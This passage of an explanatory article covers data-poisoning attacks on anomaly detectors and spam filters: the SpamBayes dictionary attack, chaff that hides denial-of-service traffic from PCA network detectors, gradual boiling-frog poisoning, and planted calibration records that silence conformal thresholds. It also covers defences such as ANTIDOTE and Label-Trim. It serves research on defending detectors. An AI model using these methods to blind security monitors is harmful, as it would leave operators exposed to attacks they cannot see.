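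Defining an availability attack by both errors suits anomaly detectors better. With the gap reduced to 2, the same poison produces 84 misses and no extra false alarms at a threshold of 3, but 159,000 false alarms and 16 misses at a threshold of 1. A test that counted only false alarms would detect the attack only at the threshold of 1, although the model is equally damaged at both.

The harm from false alarms also depends on how the system responds to them. If a filter blocks whatever it flags, its false alarms deny service directly by stopping legitimate mail or traffic. When a detector only notifies staff, false alarms block nothing but take up their attention.

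Raising the threshold especially suits an integrity attacker because it produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Barreno and colleagues observe that users may abandon a system if they notice it failing, but that the risks can be even greater if they don't notice. An availability attacker may instead want the failure to be obvious.

### The SpamBayes experiments

One of the best-measured availability attacks targeted SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. SpamBayes is a classifier trained on labelled spam and legitimate mail, not an anomaly detector, but it makes the same two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter treats as spam, and a miss is spam that reaches the inbox.

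SpamBayes scores each word by dividing the share of spam messages that contain it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain it, then smooths the result to account for rare words. The filter combines the scores of the most informative words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

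*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends messages filled with ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels them as spam, and the next retraining makes the filter treat those words as evidence of spam.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a certain word appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. If an attacker then adds 101 spam messages containing the word, it appears in 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.91. The same attack would raise the score of a word that appears in half of all legitimate mail to only 0.04. The damage therefore comes mostly from less common words, such as names and technical terms, and legitimate messages often contain several of them.

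Nelson added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, to a spam filter's 10,000 training messages. The filter then misclassified 18% of legitimate mail when the attack used an English dictionary, and 37% when it used the 90,000 most frequent words from online discussion groups. An idealised attack containing every possible word raised this to 96%. Nelson judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point.

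The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of messages, the English-dictionary version contained seven times as many words as the entire original training set.

A second experiment, with about 1,000 training messages and 1% contamination, recorded both errors:

| Attack | Legitimate mail labelled legitimate | Legitimate mail labelled unsure | Legitimate mail labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
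|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Discussion-group words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The attack increased false alarms but reduced missed spam. The share of spam that the filter labelled legitimate fell from 2.6% to zero, so a user who looked only at the spam in the inbox would have thought the filter had improved.

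New thresholds did not fully repair the filter, even though this pattern resembles a displaced threshold. Nelson and colleagues chose the two thresholds using the scores of held-back training messages. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox. They tried only two settings, so a better pair of thresholds might exist. Still, the result suggests that the attack had damaged the ordering of the scores as well as shifting them.

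### How false alarms turn into missed attacks

The spammer in these experiments wants people to see advertisements, but the poisoned filter blocks more of them than the clean one does. The attack helps the spammer only if recipients disable the filter or search the spam folder for lost mail. Nelson and colleagues expected users to do this, but they measured the filter's errors, not users' reactions.

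Some evidence suggests that false alarms change how people behave. Axelsson concluded from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. Axelsson adds that security specialists had long known that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

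*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues on simulated intrusion alarms. One group of participants trained on a set in which 52% of the alarms were real, and another on a set in which 12% were. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained with more false alarms recognised fewer of the real threats and mistook more harmless alarms for threats. A period of frequent false alarms may therefore leave analysts less accurate on both real and harmless alarms, even after it ends.

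Overloaded staff often ignore some alerts, which has much the same effect as raising the detector's threshold. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 publications and other records in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, and report that analysts suppress whole classes of alerts or skim only the most severe. Both habits create blind spots that attackers can exploit. Staff sometimes miss alarms for real attacks this way. Yang and colleagues cite the data breach at the US retailer Target, where security tools raised alerts in time but the operations centre did not act on them.

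Hand-written detection rules create similar pressure. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules matching general characteristics, which people believe catch more attacks, significantly increased analysts' workload. Narrowing these rules reduces the work but may let some attacks through.

In the worked example, staff facing 159,000 false alarms a day could raise the threshold from 1 to 3. False alarms would fall to 1,350, but detections would fall from 84 to 16. At the prices assumed earlier, even switching the detector off would cost less than leaving the threshold at 1. The poisoner would then have achieved what an integrity attacker wants, which is missed attacks, and these would include kinds of attack unrelated to the poisoned records.

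A threshold that staff raised during the flood can also stay in place after the poisoned data is gone. Suppose they settled on 4 and later retrained the detector on clean data. The gap between the means would return to 5, but with the threshold still at 4, the detector would miss 16% of attacks instead of 2.3%. It would raise only about 30 false alarms a day, so staff would have no obvious reason to lower the threshold.

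## What happened when a network traffic detector was poisoned?

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Intel tested how poisoned training data affects a detector that monitors traffic on an Internet backbone. They showed in *Antidote* (2009) that an attacker could hide a later attack from the detector by sending extra traffic through the network while it was learning. They also built a more resistant detector, called ANTIDOTE. Nelson describes the experiment at length in a 2010 thesis, which also covers the SpamBayes attacks.

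The attacker in this experiment wanted the detector to miss attacks, so most of the published figures are miss rates. The researchers also plotted ROC curves, which can distinguish a shift in the detection threshold from a loss of the detector's ability to separate attacks from normal traffic.

### How the detector works

A backbone network carries traffic between cities. It has a point of presence in each city, where local customers' traffic enters and leaves. All the traffic that enters at one point of presence and leaves at another makes up one flow. A flow from Los Angeles to Washington crosses several links, and each link also carries many other flows.

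In a denial-of-service (DoS) attack, the attacker floods a victim with traffic, which produces a sudden jump in one flow. In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004), Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed a way to detect such jumps without measuring the flows themselves. Collecting flow records at every entrance to a network is too expensive for many operators, but their routers already count the total traffic on each link. However, the other traffic on a link can hide the jump. In one example from their data, a flow has an obvious spike that is barely visible on two of the four links that carry it.

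Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, for example between day and night, and their solution relies on this. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such shared patterns. It treats the measurements from one time slot as a single point, with one coordinate for each link. The first principal component is the direction in which these points vary most. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining variance, at right angles to all the earlier ones. Lakhina and colleagues found that three or four components captured the vast majority of the variance in networks with more than 40 links.

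The detector keeps those few components as its model of normal traffic and scores each new slot by how much of it they fail to explain:

1. Subtract each link's average traffic from its current traffic.
2. Project the result onto the kept components, which gives the part that normal patterns explain.
3. Subtract that part. The rest is the residual.
4. Square the entries of the residual and add them up. The sum is the anomaly score.

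The score is ‖(I − VVᵀ)(x − c)‖², where x holds the link measurements, c holds their averages, and the columns of V are the kept components. If a jump in one flow doesn't fit the usual pattern, most of it ends up in the residual and the score is high.

The threshold comes from the Q-statistic, a formula that Jackson and Mudholkar published in 1979. The operator chooses a false alarm rate, and the formula uses the variance outside the kept components to estimate the score that normal slots should exceed at that rate. The formula assumes that the residual errors are independent and normally distributed, as Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May (2009) point out in *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, but real traffic can violate both assumptions.

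### How extra traffic hides an attack

The attacker picks the flow for the planned DoS attack and sends extra traffic, which Nelson calls chaff, along it during the training period. The amount of chaff varies strongly from one time slot to the next. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so enough added variance in one flow turns the components towards that flow. After retraining, the detector's model of normal traffic includes large swings in that flow, so a DoS attack there leaves a smaller residual.

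A simplified two-dimensional example shows how this affects the errors. Suppose the daily rhythm moves traffic along one axis with a standard deviation of 10, while the target flow fluctuates along the other with a standard deviation of 1. The detector keeps one component, which lies along the daily rhythm's axis when the data is clean. It raises an alarm if the residual exceeds 3 in either direction (a score above 9). An attack adds 5 units along the target flow's axis.

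If chaff turns the component by an angle θ towards the flow, only 5 cos θ of the attack remains in the residual. The component also no longer lines up with the daily rhythm, so part of that rhythm enters the residual, and the standard deviation of normal residuals becomes √(100 sin²θ + cos²θ).

| Turn of the component | Attack left in the residual | Spread of normal residuals | False alarm rate, threshold 3 | Miss rate, threshold 3 | Miss rate if false alarms stay at 0.27% |
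|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.27% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10° | 4.9 | 2.0 | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| 30° | 4.3 | 5.1 | 55% | 32% | 98% |
| 90° | 0 | 10 | 76% | 24% | 99.7% |

A 10° turn removes less than 2% of the attack from the residual. Almost all the damage at that angle comes from ordinary daily traffic, which doubles the spread of the normal residuals. At 90°, the residual contains none of the attack, and the detector raises an alarm on 76% of slots whether or not an attack is under way. At a fixed threshold of 3, the false alarm and missed detection rates are both higher in every poisoned row than in the clean one, so poisoning makes attacks harder to separate from normal traffic.

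The real detector for the Abilene network, on which the Berkeley and Intel team ran its tests, keeps four components. If the poisoned flow takes over one of them, the others can still describe much of the daily rhythm, so a similar turn should harm this detector less than the two-dimensional one. However, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported in an earlier summary of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, that keeping more components did not help against the poisoning.

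Some flows are vulnerable even without chaff. Nelson measured how much the residual grows when one unit of traffic is added to a flow. In models trained on clean data, the median growth was more than one unit for 99% of flows. Growth can exceed one unit because a flow crosses 4.5 links on average, so each unit of traffic is counted on several links. The exceptions were the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, where growth was consistently low. An attacker who needed one of those two flows could have escaped detection without any preparation. Poisoning can create the same weakness in a flow the attacker chooses.

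### The Abilene experiment

Abilene was a research backbone that connected universities across the United States. At the time of the recordings, it had 12 points of presence, 15 links between them, and 144 flows (12 × 12), counting traffic that entered and left at the same site. The data covered 24 weeks between March and September 2004, divided into five-minute slots, or 2,016 per week. The recordings contained the individual flows, so the researchers could change one flow and calculate how the link counts would have changed.

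For the main test, the researchers trained the detector on one week in August and tested it on the next. They chose these two weeks because PCA missed the fewest attacks in them, so the results without poisoning show the detector at its best.

The attacker controls traffic at a single point of presence, through customers' machines or a compromised router. They can add traffic but can't delay or remove anyone else's, and can't falsify the routers' reports. The attacker adds extra traffic, called chaff, throughout the training week and launches the DoS attack in the test week.

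To simulate an attack, the researchers replaced a flow's volume in one slot with a large fixed value and checked whether the detector raised an alarm. They did this for every flow in every slot of the test week, for a total of 290,304 simulated attacks. They used the same value for all flows, although a jump that is huge for a small flow may be unremarkable for a large one. Nelson acknowledges this drawback, but using a single value allowed comparison with earlier studies.

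The false alarm rate was harder to measure, because the recorded traffic could contain real anomalies that nobody had labelled. The researchers fitted each flow with an exponentially weighted moving average, which follows the main trend of a series and gives recent values the most weight. They labelled a value normal unless its distance from this average was among the largest 1% for that flow. This excludes the most irregular moments of harmless traffic, which are also the most likely to set off a false alarm, so the measured rates may be lower than an operator would see.

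The researchers varied how much the attacker knew:

- An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times.
- A locally informed attacker can see the current traffic on the link where the chaff enters, and adds more chaff the further that traffic rises above its average.
- A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do this, but it gives an idea of how bad the damage could get.

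In Nelson's solution to a simplified version of the problem, an attacker with global knowledge does best by adding all the chaff to the target flow's own links, rather than by poisoning one of the very large flows that dominate the components and then attacking a smaller flow that shares some of its links. The solution depends on an assumption about traffic variance that does not hold in practice, but it may help explain why an attacker who sees only one link can do so much harm, since that attacker already adds chaff to a link the target flow uses.

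### What happened to misses and false alarms

The detector trained on clean data missed 3.67% of the simulated attacks. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the miss rate rose to 28% for the locally informed attacker and 38% for the globally informed one. The uninformed attacker was the least successful. With 30% chaff, the globally informed attacker could reach a miss rate of 90%, although Nelson warns that that much chaff would probably reveal the poisoning.

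The team's other accounts give slightly different figures for 10% extra traffic. The 2008 summary reports that the miss rate rose sixfold, from 4% to 24%, and that only 4% extra traffic was enough to double it. *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, Rubinstein's companion thesis, reports a sevenfold rise.

These miss rates are averages for an attacker who poisons a flow and then attacks that same flow. They are weak evidence of how well the detector catches attacks elsewhere in the network. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) therefore classify the attack as targeted in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, a textbook chapter about the experiment.

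ROC curves for the locally informed attack show that the chaff also damaged the ordering of the scores. At each level of chaff from 5% to 50%, the researchers poisoned each of the 144 flows in a separate run, drew a curve for each run, and averaged the detection rates at every false alarm rate. The mean curve was well below the clean one at 10% chaff and close to the diagonal line of pure guessing at 20%.

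Nelson writes that "the detection and false alarm rates drop together rapidly" as the chaff increases. Taken literally, this means that the detector misses more attacks but raises fewer false alarms. Its operating point moves towards the corner of the ROC plot where nothing raises an alarm.

A higher threshold probably explains the drop in false alarms. Some of the chaff's variance stays outside the kept components, which raises the threshold set by the Q-statistic. The test week contains no chaff, so ordinary traffic seldom reaches that threshold.

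Lowering the threshold again can't restore the old error rates because the ROC curve has fallen. On the diagonal, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, so a detector that raises alarms on 1% of normal slots (about 20 a week) detects only 1% of attacks. Returning the miss rate to 3.67% would cause false alarms on about 96% of normal slots, or roughly 1,940 of the 2,016 slots in a quiet week.

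The chaff therefore seems to have both raised the threshold and reduced the separation of the scores.

### Poisoning the detector over several weeks

The researchers assumed that the operator retrains the PCA detector every week. An attacker can then poison it gradually, starting with a little chaff and adding more each week. Nelson calls this the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water.

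As a precaution, the simulated operator ran the current detector on the past week's traffic before each retraining and discarded every time slot that had raised an alarm. But the poison also affects the detector that does this checking, so each new model lets through slightly more poison than the last.

The researchers ran this test on simulated traffic because the real Abilene data changed so much over the six months that PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without poisoning. To build the simulation, they fitted daily and weekly cycles to each real flow, then added random noise and occasional harmless anomalies. The resulting traffic had no long-term drift, which is ideal for PCA. Nelson argues that a detector vulnerable under such good conditions would probably be vulnerable in practice too. This is a reasonable argument that the weakness exists, but the number of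 weeks an attack takes could be quite different on real traffic.

When chaff raised traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the detector was missing 50% of attacks after three weeks. At 15% a week, it was missing more than 70% after three weeks. Even at 2% a week, it was missing more than half after ten weeks.

To produce a miss rate of 50% with a single week of poisoning, an attacker had to increase traffic by about 18% at once. The gradual attack ends up adding nearly as much, since three successive increases of 5% compound to about 16%. Its advantage is that traffic changes little from one week to the next.

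The weekly cleaning removed very little of the chaff. When the chaff grew by 1%, 2% or 5% a week, the detector rejected only about 5% of it, and the rest was used to train the next model. When the chaff grew by 15% a week, the detector rejected noticeably more at first. But after about a month, the accumulated poison had affected the model so much that the rejection rate fell to the level of the slower attacks.

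### The ANTIDOTE detector

A few extreme values can greatly inflate the variance that PCA relies on, so ANTIDOTE measures spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of the distances between each value and the median of the data.

For the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the median is 12. The distances from the median are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the MAD, which is the median of those distances, is 1. If the last value is 100 instead of 14, the median and the MAD don't change, but the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to about 40. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The MAD has a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible.

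ANTIDOTE looks for the directions in which this robust measure of spread is greatest. No efficient method finds them exactly, so it uses PCA-GRID, an approximate search that Croux and others published in 2007. PCA-GRID tries many angles between pairs of directions, keeps the best one, and repeats the search on a finer scale. ANTIDOTE also replaces the average traffic with a spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the training points. In a plot of heavily poisoned Abilene data, the first component of ordinary PCA turns far towards the attacked flow, while that of PCA-GRID turns only slightly.

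The new components needed a new threshold. The residuals had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and with PCA-GRID the Q-statistic greatly underestimated their spread. It would have raised alarms on too much normal traffic. The researchers fitted a Laplace distribution to the training scores instead, since this distribution allows for more extreme values. If β is the desired false alarm rate, then:

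threshold = c + b × ln(1/(2β))

Here c is the median of the training scores and b is a measure of their spread based on the MAD. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the logarithm is about 6.2, which places the threshold 4.4 standard deviations above the centre of the Laplace distribution, compared with 3.1 for a normal distribution. The fitting method matters as much as the shape of the distribution, because a few extreme scores can't move c or b very far.

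On clean data, ANTIDOTE's average AUC was slightly lower than that of ordinary PCA. With 5% chaff from the locally informed attacker, ANTIDOTE's was already higher, and the difference grew with more chaff. PCA's average AUC fell towards 0.5 once the chaff exceeded 20%, while ANTIDOTE's stayed fairly stable. Changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUC, so this improvement must come from the robust components.

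At 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE had a higher AUC than PCA on most of the 144 flows, often by a wide margin. PCA did slightly better on some flows, but both detectors had an AUC close to 1 on those.

ANTIDOTE's miss rate was about half that of PCA at any level of chaff. With 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker, this would put it near 14%, still almost four times PCA's miss rate on clean data. Joseph and colleagues also write that ANTIDOTE keeps a significantly lower false positive rate under poisoning. This fits the ROC curves, on which the poisoned PCA detector produces many more false alarms than ANTIDOTE at the same detection rate.

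The globally informed attack was the most effective type of chaff against PCA but the least effective against ANTIDOTE. Nelson had calculated it to mislead PCA, and it had little effect on ANTIDOTE, which measures spread differently. Random chaff worked better against ANTIDOTE, though its effect was still small. It shifts roughly half of the training slots by the same amount, so the data form two groups of similar size, and any method of this type has difficulty identifying which group is the original traffic. The MAD also loses its protection when half of the data are bad.

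In the gradual attacks, ANTIDOTE did best against the most aggressive schedules. When chaff grew by 5% or 15% a week, the miss rate peaked within a few weeks and then declined, because the detector flagged more and more of the chaff as abnormal and excluded it from the next training set. When chaff grew by only 1% or 2% a week, the detector rejected about 9% of it, and the miss rate kept rising slowly. It was still below 20% after ten weeks, compared with more than 50% for PCA at the 2% rate. An attacker facing ANTIDOTE would therefore do better to add chaff slowly, but the effect would be smaller than against PCA.

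The halving of the miss rate was measured on attacks that the researchers had designed to defeat PCA, not ANTIDOTE. A real attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE could look for chaff that exploits its particular weaknesses. Nelson thinks that no attack is likely to ruin it completely, because it relies on robust estimates, but leaves the worst case as an open question.

The 2009 experiment also did not test poisoning meant to raise PCA's false alarm rate. Rubinstein and colleagues had listed such attacks as future work in 2008. All the attacks tested in 2009 were meant to cause missed detections, so the results do not show how many false alarms an availability attack could cause, or whether ANTIDOTE would resist one.

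### PCA can fail without an attacker

The clean miss rate of 3.67% comes from two favourable weeks, and other researchers had much more trouble with PCA. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, examined a week of traffic from Abilene and another from Geant, a European research backbone. They inspected each suspected anomaly by hand to find the false alarms. Small changes in the number of components the detector kept could change the false alarm rate by a factor of three or more. The best number also differed between the two networks, so an operator could not simply copy it from another site.

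Ringberg and colleagues also found what amounts to accidental poisoning. A brief event on Geant was so large that it altered the principal components, and PCA then largely failed to detect it (masking). They warn that an anomaly of this size can also distort the model of normal traffic enough to increase false alarms (swamping).

Brauckhoff and colleagues got even worse results on three weeks of traffic from SWITCH, a Swiss Internet provider. To detect 90% of the anomalies in one class of traffic, they had to accept a false alarm rate of 49%. With no false alarms, the detector found only 15% of them. Nobody had deliberately poisoned this detector, but an operator could easily mistake its ROC curve for the result of an attack.

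The researchers traced much of the problem to the assumptions behind the Q-statistic. After scaling, the score should have had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the calibration data, but its mean was 10.58, so a threshold of 3 would flag a typical normal interval. The main cause was that traffic in one interval resembles traffic in the next, which PCA doesn't take into account. The errors were therefore correlated, although the formula treats them as independent.

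Removing the daily and weekly patterns and subtracting a running average lowered the mean score to 2.2. The detector could then find more than 95% of the anomalies with a false alarm rate of 22%, which is a large improvement but still far too high for most operators. Brauckhoff and colleagues monitored 28 quantities at a single link, not the traffic volume on every link of a network, so their error rates do not apply directly to Abilene.

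The central comparison in the 2009 experiment holds despite this instability, because the clean and poisoned detectors used the same two weeks of traffic, the same number of components and the same simulated attacks. The chaff must therefore account for the difference between them. But the instability makes the result harder to use in practice, because an operator who sees a PCA detector's errors rise usually has no clean copy of the same week for comparison. Drift, a poor choice of components or one large accident could also have caused the rise.

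## How does the way the threshold is set change the damage?

Chaff raised the threshold on the Abilene network because the Q-statistic calculates it from the variance of the training data. Other rules depend on other data, so a poisoner has to reach different records to move them. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), people usually choose alarm thresholds by hand. The common ways of calculating one compare as follows:

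| Rule | What the poisoner must reach | How much poison can hide attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Formula fitted to training scores | Training data or stored scores | One extreme record, if the formula uses the mean and standard deviation |
| Quantile of training scores | Training data | A share of high-scoring records about equal to the target false alarm rate |
| Quantile of separate calibration scores | Calibration data | The same share of the calibration data |
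| Tuning on labelled validation data | Validation records or their labels | Depends on what the operator tunes for |
| Continual adaptation | Live events | The same share of recent events |

A quantile here means the score that a chosen share of the data exceeds.

### Formulas and quantiles of training scores

Suppose the operator of the idealised detector has 1,000 training scores and sets the threshold at their mean plus three standard deviations. A single false record with a score of 42 raises the threshold from 3 to about 5, where the detector misses half of all attacks. A record with a score of 400 raises the threshold to 38.

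If the threshold is instead the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores, one false record moves it up only one place in the ranking, whether the record scores 42 or 400. The false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.9%. But ten such records would stop all alarms on normal events. Formulas built on robust statistics, such as ANTIDOTE's Laplace threshold, can tolerate far more bad records, but they rely on an assumption about how the highest scores are distributed.

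Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022), in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested a fitted threshold on three years of readings from 200 smart electricity meters. Each day, their detector calculates the ratio between two kinds of average consumption across all the meters. It adds up how far the ratio strays outside its usual range over a window of days, then fits an upper and a lower limit to the sums from the training years. To change those sums directly, an attacker must get into the server or database that holds them before the fitting starts. An attacker with less access can falsify the readings of some meters.

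Falsifying three months of readings to understate consumption lowered the daily ratio and the lower limit, as expected, but surprisingly it also raised the upper limit. The usual range for each calendar day is an average over several years, so the false readings lowered it, leaving the unaltered readings from the other training year far above it. The same poisoned data therefore made it easier to miss attacks that overstate consumption as well as attacks that understate it.

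Bhattacharjee and colleagues also changed how they fitted the limits. In a least-squares fit, a record has more influence on the limit the further away it lies. With the Cauchy loss, a different measure of error, that influence fades once a record is far enough away. The Cauchy versions did best at limiting the revenue lost to undetected attacks, but they raised more false alarms. Without poisoning, they raised one about every 46 days, or roughly eight a year, while the least-squares version raised no more than about one a year. Poisoning the meters lengthened the Cauchy versions' interval to between 104 and 115 days, which suggests that it still widened their limits somewhat.

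If a model is flexible, a threshold based on its training scores will be too low even when nobody has poisoned the data. The model fits its training records more closely than new ones, so it gives the training records scores that are too low. In the extreme case, a nearest-neighbour detector counts each training record as its own neighbour and gives every one a score of zero.

Calibrating on separate data avoids this. The detector in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), for example, takes its threshold from an upper quantile of the scores in a calibration period that the operator assumes was normal. But the separate data may be poisoned too. Engineers typically split one large set of records at random into training and calibration parts, so any poison in the records probably enters both.

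### The conformal p-value

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out what contamination does to the quantile rule. They use conformal prediction, a family of methods that gives statistical guarantees for any model by comparing new scores with calibration scores. For a new event and n calibration scores, the conformal p-value is:

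p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p is at most α, the target false alarm rate. With 1,000 calibration scores and a target of 1%, this happens when at most nine calibration scores equal or exceed the new one, so the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score.

The guarantee requires the calibration events and the new normal event to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. Ten of those places raise an alarm, so the false alarm rate is 10/1,001, just under 1%. The scores can have any distribution.

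That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. With a single set of 1,000 scores, the actual rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes corrections that give a guarantee for the operator's own set at a chosen confidence level, but they usually make the detector less sensitive.

### What hidden outliers do to the threshold

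Suppose now that the calibration set contains n₀ normal events and n₁ unnoticed outliers. Lemma 2.2 of Bashari and colleagues gives an upper bound on the false alarm rate:

false alarm rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − E[F̂₁(Q̂)])

- Q̂ is the threshold that the contaminated calibration set produces.
- F̂₁(Q̂) is the share of the hidden outliers that score at or below this threshold.
- E denotes the average over random draws of the calibration data.

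The proof counts places in the ranking, including the new event's own. A share α of these places lies above the threshold, and a normal event cannot occupy one that an outlier already holds. If outliers held their proportional share of the places above the threshold, F̂₁(Q̂) would equal 1 − α, the bracket would be zero and the bound would equal the target. Outliers usually score higher than normal events, so they hold more than their share, which makes the bracket positive and brings the false alarm rate below the target.

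Suppose again that there are 1,000 calibration scores and a 1% target, and that five of the scores belong to hidden outliers that score higher than every normal event. A new event raises an alarm only if at most nine calibration scores are above it. The outliers account for five of those nine, so a normal event raises an alarm only if at most four of the 995 normal calibration scores are above it. The chance of that is 5/996, or 0.50%. The lemma gives almost the same answer, because all five outliers lie above the threshold, so F̂₁(Q̂) is 0 and the bound is 0.01 − (5/996) × 0.99, which also rounds to 0.50%.

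With twenty hidden outliers, a new normal event always has at least twenty calibration scores above it and never raises an alarm. The threshold is now the tenth-highest outlier score. A new attack of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 21st among the outliers, and only the top ten ranks raise an alarm, so the detector misses 11 attacks in 21. Because eleven of the twenty outliers score at or below the threshold, the lemma gives a slightly loose bound of 0.10% on the false-alarm rate, which is actually zero.

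| Hidden outliers among 1,000 calibration scores | False alarm rate | Similar attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0% |
| 9 | 0.10% | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 9% |
| 20 | 0 | 52% |
| 50 | 0 | 80% |

The damage in the example comes entirely from threshold displacement. Every attack still scores higher than every normal event, so the AUC is 1 in every row, and a threshold set on clean data would catch all the attacks.

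A deliberate poisoner can do better than the last column implies, because the planted records don't have to resemble the later attack. Ten planted records that score higher than the attack are enough to hide it every time.

Accidental contamination often has a milder effect, since outliers and normal events overlap. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) applies the method to particle physics, where traces of a new particle can leak into data that should contain only known background events. In a simulation where leaked events made up 5% of the calibration data, the false alarm rate was about 0.9%, below the 5% target. Araz and Spannowsky describe this as failing safe, because in their field a false discovery is worse than a missed one. An intrusion detector with the same problem would raise few false alarms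 but overlook attacks.

### Why it is easier to silence a detector than to flood it

Poison in the calibration data can also lower the threshold, but this is a much weaker attack. Let a share e of a large calibration set be poison that scores below every normal event. The threshold still leaves a share α of all calibration scores above it, and all of those now belong to normal events. Since normal events make up only 1 − e of the set, the share of them above the threshold is:

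false alarm rate = α / (1 − e)

If the poison instead outscores every normal event, it uses up part of the α, and the remainder is:

false alarm rate = (α − e) / (1 − e), or zero once e reaches α

With a target false alarm rate of 1%, low-scoring poison in 5% of the calibration data raises the actual rate only to 1.05%, and the rate doubles when such poison makes up half of the data. High-scoring poison stops all alarms on normal events once it makes up 1% of the data. Lowering the target to reduce the workload makes the detector easier to silence, since at a target of 0.1%, one high-scoring poisoned record in a thousand is enough.

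Lemma 2.2 leads to the same ceiling. F̂₁(Q̂) can't exceed 1, and setting it to 1 gives α + α × n₁/(n₀ + 1), which is close to α/(1 − e) for a large set.

The ceiling assumes that the remaining normal records are a fair sample, so an attacker who can choose which records to overwrite can do more damage. For example, replacing the 50 highest of 1,000 normal scores with low ones makes the old 60th-highest score the new threshold, and false alarms rise to 6%.

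Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, defend against an attacker who alters up to k calibration records. They work with classifiers that output a set of possible labels, and they guarantee that the set contains the true one. Their method considers every original dataset the attacker could have started from and uses the most cautious of the resulting thresholds.

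For an anomaly detector, this caution means setting a higher threshold. If an attacker could have changed any five of the 1,000 scores by any amount, the operator would use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. This preserves the guarantee about false alarms but lets more attacks through, and if the attacker was trying to raise the threshold, the correction raises it further.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) allows for poison in both the training and the calibration data, and sets separate requirements for attacks that remove labels and attacks that add them. A prediction set is "coverage reliable" if the attacker can't remove a label from it and "size reliable" if the attacker can't add one. When a detector decides whether "normal" is a possible label, removing that label causes a false alarm and adding it causes a miss, so an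 operator needs both properties.

Calibration can be easier to poison when the scores come from many organisations or devices. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) considers malicious participants who can report false scores without having to craft suspicious events. Reporting values near zero lowers the shared threshold, reporting the maximum raises it, and adding random noise makes it unreliable. If such participants supplied 5% of the scores for an undefended detector with a 1% false-alarm target, the zeros would have almost no effect, but the maximum values would stop it from raising alarms.

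These formulas describe all the damage only if the scoring model is clean. Araz and Spannowsky warn that false alarms can exceed the target if contamination also reaches the model's training data, since a model that has learned from the outliers may give them low scores. With separate calibration data, the false alarm rate still can't exceed α/(1 − e), because the lemma holds for any model. Missed attacks have no similar limit, because a poisoned model can score attacks like normal events and so miss them even if every calibration record is genuine.

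### Deleting or labelling the highest scores

Bashari and colleagues show that deleting the highest scores from the calibration set, a method they call Naive-Trim, overcorrects for hidden outliers. Outliers tend to have the highest scores, but some normal events also score high, and without them the calibration set understates how high normal scores can go. Deleting the 30 highest scores from a clean set of 1,000 makes the original 39th-highest score the new threshold, so a detector with a 1% target raises alarms on 3.9% of normal events.

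Their alternative, Label-Trim, uses a small amount of expert time:

1. Score all the calibration records and sort them.
2. Have a person check the m highest-scoring records.
3. Remove only those that the person confirms as outliers.
4. Calculate conformal p-values from the records that remain.

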